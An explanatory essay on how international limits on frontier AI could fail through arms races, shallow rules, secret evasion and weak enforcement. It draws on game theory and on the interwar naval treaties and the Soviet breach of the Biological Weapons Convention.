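# How international rules on advanced AI could fail through races and evasion

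## What it means for an international rule to fail

International rules on advanced AI are commitments between states about how governments and companies may build, test and use the most capable AI systems. They may rest on a treaty, a joint declaration or an unwritten understanding. Political scientists use the word "regime" for the rules on an issue, the institutions that administer them and the habits that grow up around both. States have built regimes to govern warships, biological weapons, nuclear tests, whaling and damage to the ozone layer. Some changed what governments did, while others broke down or lasted for decades without much effect on their members' behavior. Strict international limits on AI are still mostly proposals, so much of the evidence about how they might fail comes from these older cases.

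A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. No world authority can compel these companies or their governments, and each has reasons to move first, because companies want customers and investors and states want military and economic power. This can start a race in which each side speeds up and accepts more risk, mainly because it fears the other will get ahead. The pattern was already visible when Just Security published the essay *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. According to the essay, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2022. Most governments then worried more about regulating too much than too little, since strict rules might drive the work abroad.

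### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

A government complies with a rule when its behaviour matches what the rule says, whether or not the rule caused that behaviour. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, uses the word effectiveness only for the desired change in behaviour that a rule causes, compared with what would have happened without it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Many of these states were not trying to acquire them anyway, so the treaty explains very little of their compliance, though it may matter a great deal to the few that were tempted. Governments can also comply by accident. When the economies of the former Soviet Union collapsed, factories shut and discharges fell, so the successor states fully complied with pollution treaties that they had done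 nothing to carry out.

A rule can also change behavior even when people often break it, and a demanding rule of this kind can do more good than an easy one that everyone obeys. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, yet limits hold speeds down. In the first months after Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5%. Los Angeles has failed for decades to meet American clean-air standards, but its days over the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to fewer than 60 in 1999. Raustiala grants that other causes may have contributed.

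Demanding rules differ from easy ones in depth. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define depth as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty, so analysts estimate it from conditions when the treaty was signed or from the trend before then. Downs and his co-authors admit that both estimates are crude.

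### Six ways to fail

1. No agreement, and an open race. Governments talk, or do not, and nothing limits what anyone builds. Each then sets its pace by its fears about the others.

2. Rules too shallow to matter. Everyone signs and everyone complies, because the text permits what they had planned. SALT II, the American–Soviet arms agreement of 1979, cut the number of launchers but left room for the total of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%, by the reckoning of Downs and colleagues.

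3. Secret evasion. A party keeps its declared sites within the limit and does the forbidden work somewhere else, perhaps in a data centre that it never reported. If it then dashes for the finished capability before others can respond, arms controllers speak of breakout.

4. Displacement. Competition moves from what the rule limits to what it leaves unlimited. A cap on the computing power that goes into training an AI model could have this result, since, as Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out, better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation.

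5. Open withdrawal. A state announces that it is leaving, or simply stops observing the rule in plain view. Nobody is deceived, but the states that held back may have lost time they cannot recover.

6. Detection that brings no response. The other parties learn of the breach and then quarrel over the evidence, or decide that it threatens somebody else. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, observed that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian states little interest in Iraq.

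One regime can fail in several of these ways in turn. Distinguishing them is useful because they need different remedies. More inspectors may expose secret evasion, but they cannot fix a rule that was shallow from the start, or make members act on a breach they already know about and are unwilling to address.

### The dilemma between two states

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between holding back and racing. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

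| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A does better by racing (4 rather than 3). If B races, A still does better by racing (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not solve it, because each side still does just as much better by racing after signing as before.

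Repeated rounds can sustain restraint. If A answers any cheating by racing from then on, B gains one point in the round in which it cheats and loses one point in every round after that. With these numbers, restraint can last as long as each round counts for at least half as much as the one before. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) summarises the general result from game theory: patient players can sustain cooperation when they detect and punish cheating well enough. Both conditions could be hard to meet in AI, where a government may expect the contest to end after very few rounds.

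The game changes if each state prefers mutual restraint to winning alone, for example because it thinks a rushed system would endanger its maker too. The 3s and 4s in the table then trade places, so joint restraint yields 4 each and racing against a state that holds back yields 3. A should now hold back if B holds back, and race if B races. This game is called the stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whose work Dasdan draws on, interpreted the rivalry between states in both ways.

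A stag hunt has two stable outcomes, one good and one bad, and which one the players reach depends on trust. With the swapped numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above one half. If being left behind is worth 0 rather than 1, the chance has to exceed two thirds. So two governments that both want restraint can still end up racing. Verification, the process by which parties judge whether others comply, only has to reassure the parties in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it has to deter violations, which takes penalties as well as information.

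### When cheating pays

A simple test captures the deterrence problem. Cheating pays when

gain per month × expected months undetected > loss once caught.

If a breach is worth $1 billion a month to the cheat and inspectors have a 10% chance of finding it in any given month, it lasts ten months on average, and the penalty must cost the cheat more than $10 billion to deter it. If the monthly chance is 30%, the breach lasts a little over three months on average, and the penalty needed falls to about $3.3 billion. (These figures and the ones that follow are hypothetical.) Better detection can therefore substitute for harsher penalties, up to a point.

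In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the strategist Fred Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if he fears consequences that outweigh his gains. A natural response to cheating is to restore the military balance that would have existed without the treaty. Iklé thought this a weak deterrent, because a cheat who is caught only ends up back where he started. Roberts quotes his summary of the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the test above, the loss is then close to zero, so almost any gain is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Iklé concluded that the injured side must visibly be ready to go further, spending more on its own defence and accepting more intense military competition.

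The harder case is a lead that cannot be reversed. Suppose that six months of secret work would put a state so far ahead that nobody could afterwards punish it. The size of the penalty would not matter after that point, so the rule would depend on the chance of detecting the work within six months. If inspectors have a 10% chance of detecting it each month, the state stays hidden for all six months with probability 0.9^6, or about 53%, so inspection would fail more often than not. With a 30% monthly chance, the probability falls to 0.7^6, or about 12%. Reducing it to 5% would require a monthly detection chance of nearly 40%.

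The other states also need time to respond. If they take two months to agree on something that stops the work, the cheating state has to stay hidden for only four months, and its chances of doing so rise to 66% and 24%. Daley makes the same point about AI in particular, arguing that a regime provides information but no warning if it discovers a forbidden training run after the model exists and somebody has copied it.

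The calculation also assumes that the chance of detection each month is independent of earlier months, but a well-hidden site tends to stay well hidden. If half of all possible sites are entirely beyond the inspectors' reach, and inspectors have a 20% chance each month of finding a site in the other half, the average chance of detection in the first month is still 10%. However, the probability that a site goes undetected for six months rises from 53% to 63%.

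Analysts disagree about whether any lead in AI would be decisive, and the answer affects whether states would agree to rules. As Daley notes, a state that expects to win a lasting advantage has no reason to accept monitoring. A state that is behind would welcome it. The two sides are most likely to reach an agreement while neither can be sure that a temporary lead would last.

### Why inspection is hard to agree

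States seldom allow the inspections that could expose cheating, even though both sides would save the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspections reveal too much. A visit that confirms the absence of forbidden weapons may also show where the air defences are, how badly the army maintains its tanks or which officers might join a coup.

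Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that watches it. The watching state offers a reward for restraint and withdraws it on discovering a breach. Without inspections, a deal can hold if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watcher notices an attempt. S is the total value the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is what the newly armed state gains over what it would get if punished, k is the cost of arming, and δ is the weight both sides put on the next round. The left side is the largest reward on offer, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to arm. Quick and powerful weapons raise the temptation, and poor intelligence lowers the chance of losing the reward.

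Inspections raise τ, which makes cheating easier to deter. But they may also help the inspecting state in a war or an arms race, and beyond some level of access that state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. A deal with inspections therefore needs enough access to satisfy the inspecting state without endangering the inspected one, and sometimes no level of access does both. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat and however slow the response, because the states could make monitoring as close to perfect as they needed.

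Coe and Vaynman's cases include Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. American intelligence agencies knew how well Iraq had hidden its work in the past, so they did not take a lack of evidence to mean that the programmes had stopped. This misjudgement contributed to the war of 2003. Iraq, the great-power rivalries of the interwar years and the superpower rivalry of the Cold War belong to a set of cases that accounts for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure reflects the importance of the rivalries and does not mean that fear of inspectors caused 40% of all arming. Coe and Vaynman claim only that this fear explains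 a substantial part of the failures.

The severity of the problem depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined how easily an observer can tell the military form of twenty-four kinds of armament from the civilian form, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each one. Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, and states have managed to limit them. Military and civilian nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but the technology has few enough uses that states can tolerate intensive inspection. Warships and aircraft are so widely used that inspectors are unwelcome, but satellites and spies can usually recognise them from a distance. Where a technology is both widely used and hard to identify as military or civilian, as with drones, cyber weapons and military hardware in space, Vaynman and Volpe find a "dead zone"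 in which almost no agreement has emerged.

Computing power for AI, or compute, does not fit neatly into any of these groups. Daley notes that some features of large training runs make monitoring easier, since each run needs thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and a building to house them. But the same building may serve a chatbot, a laboratory and an intelligence agency, and an inspector checking how much computation went into one model could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. Better software for analysing the records will catch more cheating but also reveal more secrets. Governments then release less data, which increases suspicion and demands for access. Daley proposes separating the evidence of compliance from everything else before the evidence leaves the building, but whether that can work against a determined state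 is, in his word, conjecture.

### Why states break rules

The choice of remedy depends on why governments break their promises, and scholars disagree about why they do. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally tend to keep their promises. Officials have little time, so they follow the existing rule instead of weighing its advantages and disadvantages each time. Long negotiations fit a treaty to the interests of the states it will bind. Governments also feel bound by law, or at least know that others will treat a broken promise as worse than an unfriendly act. If the Soviet Union had built a nationwide missile defence with no treaty against it, the United States would have responded with a measured move of its own, but building one in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have damaged every part of the relationship.

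On this view, most lapses are unintentional. They come from ambiguous language, from governments that lack the money or staff to do what they promised, and from social or economic changes outside their control. The remedy is to manage compliance through clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness. Sanctions, it holds, are expensive, hard to organise and seldom effective. Chayes and Chayes do not claim to have proved the assumption behind this view, and they doubt that anyone could. They ask, for example, how one should score Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

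Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but deny that it shows what the managers think it shows. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have hurt the local orchestras. She counts wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a better-funded one, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States similarly choose which treaties to make. They rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to be broken, so high compliance may mean only that they chose treaties they could keep without much enforcement.

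In one model of tariffs, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them, and each can punish the other's cheating by raising tariffs again for a time. In the worked example, sustaining a 5% cut requires a threat of two periods of punishment, and even a threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact numbers matter little, but the reason for them applies in other fields too. When a treaty requires larger changes, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of keeping the treaty.

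The history of trade fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used authorised sanctions only once. When they agreed on much deeper commitments and founded the World Trade Organization, they made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Arms control fits less well, because the treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic arsenals contained deep commitments but no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system on whose behaviour the comparison is based no longer existed. That reply is weak for the missile treaty, which the superpowers signed in 1987, when the Soviet Union still existed.

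Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence for their view. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. The rules then required separate tanks for ballast water. These tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet almost all owners fitted them. The managerial camp can point out that a port official can see a tank but not a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues add that the official could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Visibility and the penalty worked together, and neither would probably have worked as well alone.

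A rule that really held back frontier AI would be deep, since it would require states and companies to give up something they badly want. High compliance with shallow treaties is poor evidence that they would comply with such a rule. The managers' diagnosis is still relevant, however. Daley asks how a regime should count a training run split between several firms. Until the parties settle such questions, a government that exceeds the limit could be honestly confused or could merely claim to be.

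## The naval limitation treaties of 1922–1936

Battleships and battlecruisers, known together as capital ships, were the strategic weapons of the early twentieth century. After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan all planned to build more of them. Japan's parliament voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Costlow (2022) reports in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that Japan's naval budget grew nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson proposed more than 50 new first-line ships, which the U.S. Navy said would have made the American fleet surpass the British one.

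Governments also had reasons to stop. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, and *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) describes press barons campaigning against warships as a waste of money. American voters did not much want to pay for a race, though their country was the most likely to win it. President Warren Harding used that advantage as a threat. He invited the other naval powers to a conference in Washington, and told a journalist beforehand that if they would not agree, the United States would race in earnest. Austen Chamberlain, Britain's finance minister, and Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, each expected the Americans to outbuild his country.

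### What the Washington treaty fixed

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by naming the ships that each navy should give up. They included 26 under construction, 15 of them American, seven Japanese and four British. Five powers signed the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) the following February. The table shows the treaty's ceilings, the number of ships each power could keep at first, and the tonnage given up. The ship numbers come from the schedules reproduced by San Diego State University, and the tonnage given up comes from Michael Krepon's essay in Arms Control Wonk, *Naval Treaties* (2012).

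| | Capital ships kept at first | Capital ship ceiling (tons) | Aircraft carrier ceiling (tons) | Capital ship tonnage given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 | 771,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 | 415,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 | – |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 | – |

The ceilings gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns of more than 16 inches. With a few listed exceptions, no navy could start building a capital ship for ten years from November 1921, a pause known as the building holiday. Each navy had six months to disable the ships it was giving up immediately and eighteen months to sink them or break them up, though it could keep one as a target.

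Japan's admirals had wanted 70% of American strength and got 60%. In return, Japan secured a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. An American fleet that crossed the ocean to fight Japan would have no well-equipped base nearby. In a 2010 essay for the U.S. Naval Institute, the historian Roger Dingman treats this exchange as the conference's essential bargain.

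### The race stops

The three largest navies scrapped or cancelled 66 capital ships, and Dingman finds that they followed the scrapping rules precisely. Finance ministers cut naval budgets. From the signing of the treaty to the end of 1936, the United States and Japan laid down no new battleships, and Britain laid down only the two that the treaty expressly allowed. In 1937 Britain laid down five, and the United States and Japan laid down one each. Britain laid down the first two on 1 January, the day after the limits lapsed.

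Some of this restraint would have happened without the treaty. Costlow argues that arms control mostly ratifies what governments have already decided. Since 1919 Britain had based its budgets on the assumption that it would fight no great war for ten years, and the US Congress wanted to spend less. Katō Tomosaburō had concluded that Japan could never complete its sixteen-ship programme and wanted a chance to drop it. The treaty therefore begins to look shallow by the test Downs and colleagues propose, which is how far an agreement moves states from what they would have done without it.

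But naval officials in Tokyo did not expect restraint without a treaty. In a message to Katō during the conference, which Costlow himself quotes, they warned that if the talks broke down, competition in shipbuilding would be "far keener than at present". Even if all three governments wanted to stop, they could still have kept building out of fear of one another, as in the stag hunt. The treaty made it safer for each government to cut because each could see the others cutting too.

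### Competition moves to cruisers

The treaty limited other surface warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit their number. Navies began building heavy cruisers up to those limits. Japan's were faster and more heavily gunned than American ones, and its navy intended them as substitutes for battleships, according to the historian Sadao Asada, whom Costlow quotes. Competition in destroyers and submarines also grew. The United States responded slowly. Congress authorised eight large cruisers in the mid-1920s but at first paid for only two.

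The competition had moved to smaller ships, but a heavy cruiser had less than a third of the tonnage of the largest battleship the treaty allowed, so Krepon goes too far in calling the building holiday a "fiction". The first attempt to limit this new competition failed at Geneva in 1927. Britain insisted on keeping more cruisers than anyone else, the United States wanted to extend the battleship ratio to smaller ships, and Japan wanted a better ratio than it had.

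The stock-market crash of 1929 made savings attractive again, and in 1930 the three powers agreed in London to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. *Disarmament in Perspective*, a 1968 study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, estimates that more than 70% of their warships were then subject to controls. The London treaty, formally the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also extended the battleship holiday through 1936.

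Agreement required a complicated compromise over Japan's share. Japan could have 69.75% of American strength in the smaller classes as a whole, but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers. To soften the heavy cruiser limit, the United States agreed not to finish its last ship of that class until 1938. Japan's ratio in heavy cruisers would therefore stand at 72.2% in 1935 and then decline. The powers had also promised to meet again in 1935, so Japan's admirals would be negotiating just before their position worsened.

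### Checking without inspectors

None of the naval treaties provided for inspectors, and the 1968 study found no sign that the negotiators had considered them. The Washington treaty required each power to tell the others which capital ships and carriers it was replacing, and to give the keel-laying date, completion date, dimensions and displacement of each new one. For other information, governments apparently relied on intelligence, including reports from naval attachés at their embassies abroad. This approach suited battleships because they took years to build in large shipyards and were easy to count once they were at sea.

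A ship's weight was harder to check. The limits applied to "standard displacement", the weight of a ship fully manned and equipped but without fuel or reserve boiler water. No ship sailed in that condition, so an outsider had to estimate the figure. Some navies took advantage of this. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than 1,000 tons. Germany, which accepted naval limits in a separate agreement with Britain in 1935, declared the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons and built it about 6,000 tons heavier.

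The 1968 study concluded that the signatories had honoured the naval treaties, and it found no support for the charge that Germany had built oversized battleships. That verdict was too generous on tonnage. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, acknowledges "extensive cheating" but argues that critics have treated the treaties unfairly.

Cheating on this scale would have gained Japan much less than the parity it openly demanded in the mid-1930s. If Japan had secretly made every capital ship in its 315,000-ton allowance 10% too heavy, it would have gained 31,500 tons, or roughly one battleship, and its tonnage would have risen from 60% to 66% of the United States' allowance. Parity would have added 210,000 tons.

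The lack of inspection also allowed mistrust to grow. American officers suspected Japan of fortifying the Pacific islands it governed under a League of Nations mandate, which foreign naval observers could not visit. The 1968 study reports that Japanese records did not support this suspicion, but at the time it helped persuade American officials that Japan would not keep its promises. Officers who had at first scorned inspection came to want it.

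The same study found no meaningful link between inspection and compliance across the arms agreements of the period. The Versailles treaty, which disarmed Germany, had the most elaborate inspections and far more violations than the naval treaties. But this comparison is weak evidence against inspections, because the victors sent inspectors into Germany to enforce terms it had never accepted, while the naval powers had negotiated the terms of their treaties.

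### Japan leaves

The Washington treaty faced opposition in Japan from the start. On the day the government accepted the 60% ratio, Katō Kanji, a senior officer who did not share his minister's outlook, shouted that war with America had begun. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) traces the growth of this opposition within the Naval General Staff during the 1920s. Katō Tomosaburō, who became prime minister and built up a faction in favour of the treaty, died in 1923. In 1930 Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's help to get the London treaty past the navy. A gunman shot him soon afterwards, and he died of his wounds months later. Katō Kanji's allies later drove supporters of the treaties out of influential posts.

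Resentment of the ratio cannot by itself explain when Japan left, because Japan had kept to its inferior share throughout the 1920s. As Oh (2025) points out, it did so even after the United States passed a law excluding Japanese immigrants in 1924. Dingman gives more weight to changes in economics and politics. In the 1920s governments had believed that cutting military spending would bring prosperity, but in the 1930s spending on warships seemed to revive growth. Japan had also invaded Manchuria and walked out of the League of Nations. In *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, Fatton (2017) argues that the navy was doing its job when it opposed limits it thought dangerous, and that the failure was that civilian leaders could not overrule it.

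Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw. Its ambassador, Saito, told the Americans that his government wanted to end the ratio system and had no intention of enlarging its navy aggressively. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, replied that nations were entitled to equal security but not to equal armaments, and that the limits would remain in force until the end of 1936. The withdrawal was lawful and announced in advance, as were several later withdrawals from nuclear treaties.

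Britain and the United States refused Japan parity, and its delegates walked out of a second London conference in January 1936. The remaining powers agreed to limit battleship guns to 14 inches. Under the treaty text held by the National Library of New Zealand, the limit would return to 16 inches if any of the Washington signatories had not accepted the lower one by April 1937, so Japan could loosen the rule for everyone by staying out.

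### Did restraint weaken the states that obeyed?

Samuel Eliot Morison, a historian of the American navy in the Second World War, blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. Costlow's criticism is that Congress hesitated to pay for ships that the next treaty might scrap, and that the British Admiralty found it awkward to request more aircraft carriers while politicians were hoping for further cuts. Both countries then rearmed late. In September 1941 Japanese officials argued in a government paper that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, and that waiting would therefore mean surrendering without a fight.

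The United States did not build up to the treaty limits, which weakens the critics' argument. According to Krepon, American plans in 1936 did not aim to reach treaty strength until 1942. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in London in 1930, later blamed Congress, the president and public opinion for the shortage of ships. Limits well above the fleet's actual size can hardly have kept it small. The 1968 study adds that, given this reluctance to build, the gap might have been much wider without any limit on Japan.

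The ban on new bases constrained the United States, but Japan would probably not have accepted the 60% ratio without it, and it lapsed almost five years before Pearl Harbor. It also had an unexpected benefit, since according to Dingman the shortage of bases and money pushed American admirals to rethink carriers, submarines and long-distance operations. The critics' remaining argument is that the expectation of another treaty lulled Congress into spending less. It probably did, but nobody can say how much more Congress would have spent otherwise.

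The naval treaties held off a battleship race among the three largest navies for about fifteen years, which should count as a success even though the limits were temporary. The success would have been greater if Britain and the United States had made better use of Japan's two years' notice of withdrawal. Maurer and Maurer write that after Japan walked out in 1936, President Franklin Roosevelt still tried to draw it back through American restraint. He waited until the late 1930s to order a fleet that Japan could not match, and Japan attacked before that fleet was ready.

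### How far the comparison with AI goes

The data centres that train frontier AI resemble battleships in that they are large, expensive and countable, and only a few powers can build them at the leading scale. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws on the nuclear record and expresses qualified optimism about verifying limits on AI development that needs very large amounts of compute. Under the naval treaties, Japan accepted a lower rank while its leaders believed they would lose an open race, but rejected it once they doubted America's will to compete and saw the ratio as an insult. A fixed ratio of American to Chinese compute could become a grievance in the same way.

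Other features of AI make it harder to limit than warships were. Attachés could learn a good deal about a warship by looking at it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control has relied on physical measurements, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen. A finished model is also a set of files that can be copied, unlike a battleship, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that agreements are harder to hold together when more actors can get the technology. Tonnage was also a steadier guide to fighting power than compute is to a model's abilities, since better algorithms can get around a compute limit.

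Other states could also have less time to respond if limits on AI ended. Japan laid down the Yamato, the largest battleship in the world, in November 1937, and it entered service four years later, just after Pearl Harbor. Two years' notice and a long construction period gave the other powers ample warning, even if they used it poorly. In AI, two years is long enough for several generations of models, and a state that had prepared during its notice period could train a new model within months of the limits ending.

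## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

Biological weapons are harder to monitor than battleships, because a laboratory that makes them can look much like one that makes vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, bans them outright. It has 189 members, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026). Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no protective or peaceful purpose. They also renounce the weapons that would deliver these agents, and promise not to pass the agents or the weapons to others.

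The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspection body. Britain's first draft included on-site checks and a ban on research, but *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both when they settled the final text. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where both superpowers held a veto.

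The treaty required far more of the Soviet Union than of the United States. President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, before negotiations on the final text began, so the United States gave up almost nothing by signing. The Soviet Union had run a programme since 1928 and would have had to close it to comply.

### A secret programme under civilian cover

Instead, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved an expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. The work went to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and to Biopreparat, a new and nominally civilian organisation. The Federation of American Scientists describes Biopreparat as a pharmaceutical and vaccine company whose staff split their time about evenly between new weapons and cures, so its civilian cover was partly true.

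Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories at its peak. The two site counts probably cover different things, but by either count this was the largest biological weapons programme in history. At least seven or eight of the plants were in reserve, ready to begin production if a major war with the United States seemed near.

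The programme came closest to public exposure in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Urals city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, and in 1980 the US government asked for an explanation. Soviet officials repeated the meat story, and in 1988 they sent doctors to the United States to present it. Some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by Meselson visited the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

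The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. CounterVortex's *Biopreparat* reports that he described a programme ten times larger than Western experts had thought. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and provided much more information.

The treaty had been in force for about 175 months when Pasechnik defected. This single case gives a crude estimate of a 1 in 175 chance of exposure per month, far below the 10% in the earlier hypothetical example. At that rate, a cheat would have about a 97% chance of staying hidden for six months.

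### Why exposure took so long and changed so little

Satellite photographs showed the Soviet sites but not the work done inside them. Treaty members did not have to declare their laboratories, so Western analysts had no official account to compare with what they saw. They also had no right to visit. Secrecy inside the programme limited what even a defector could reveal. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions.

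Suspicion after Sverdlovsk led to little because the evidence was open to dispute and the Soviet Union could veto any action by the Security Council. The United States also damaged its credibility by accusing the Soviet Union and its allies in 1981 of using toxins in Southeast Asia. Scientists later identified some of the supposed evidence as bee droppings. The United States had no obvious way to retaliate either. Iklé saw restoring the military balance as the natural response to cheating, but the United States had given up biological weapons because it saw little use for them, and it did not want them back.

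Pasechnik's account removed most of the doubt, yet the programme survived. President George Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and their officials pressed the Soviet leadership to shut it down as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, by Leitenberg's count. Politburo papers prove that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied that it existed. He was also losing power, and his military officials habitually lied to him. Western governments kept their complaints private, probably because they needed his cooperation on German reunification and on other arms treaties.

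Under American pressure, Russia's first president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme, which had continued until March of that year. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their posts. After further defections, Russia agreed in September 1992 to open its military biological sites to British and American visitors. Russian negotiators then stalled over the details until the talks ended in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014, and nobody outside Russia knows when, or whether, the offensive work stopped. According to Zilinskas, senior officials under Vladimir Putin went back to claiming that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

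### What the Soviet leaders believed

The documents that record the decision to expand the programme are still secret, so historians must infer the motives. Zilinskas stresses rivalry with the West and the ambitions of Soviet biologists, whose field had fallen far behind and who promoted the new genetics as a source of weapons so that the state would pay for it. On this account, the programme had domestic supporters who would have wanted it whatever the Americans did.

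Soviet leaders may also have thought that the United States was cheating. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological work. Even after Nixon's decision, a double agent passed on messages claiming that the offensive programme continued in secret. The White House learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. A history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggests that the belief in American cheating led Soviet officials to increase anthrax production, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012).

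Leitenberg later told Congress that the deception had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty. He based this on interviews with former officials and on Central Committee papers that do not mention the American messages. Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence. The two claims are also compatible, since false reports could have enlarged one part of a programme that Moscow would have expanded anyway. Inspections of American sites might have corrected the false belief but could not have removed the other motives.

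### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would add compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspicious ones. The chairman produced a full draft in the spring of 2001. That July the United States rejected both the draft and the approach behind it, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) emphasizes the concern about proprietary information. The main American pharmaceutical association had also opposed routine visits.

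The two American objections together amount to the dilemma that Coe and Vaynman describe, and the United States had military secrets to protect. In September 2001, journalists revealed that its agencies had been running secret projects to study biological threats. The US government called the projects defensive, but some arms controllers thought they came close to the treaty's limits. Supporters of the protocol replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder and more expensive. They could not test this, because the negotiators worked by consensus and one major power's refusal was enough to end the talks.

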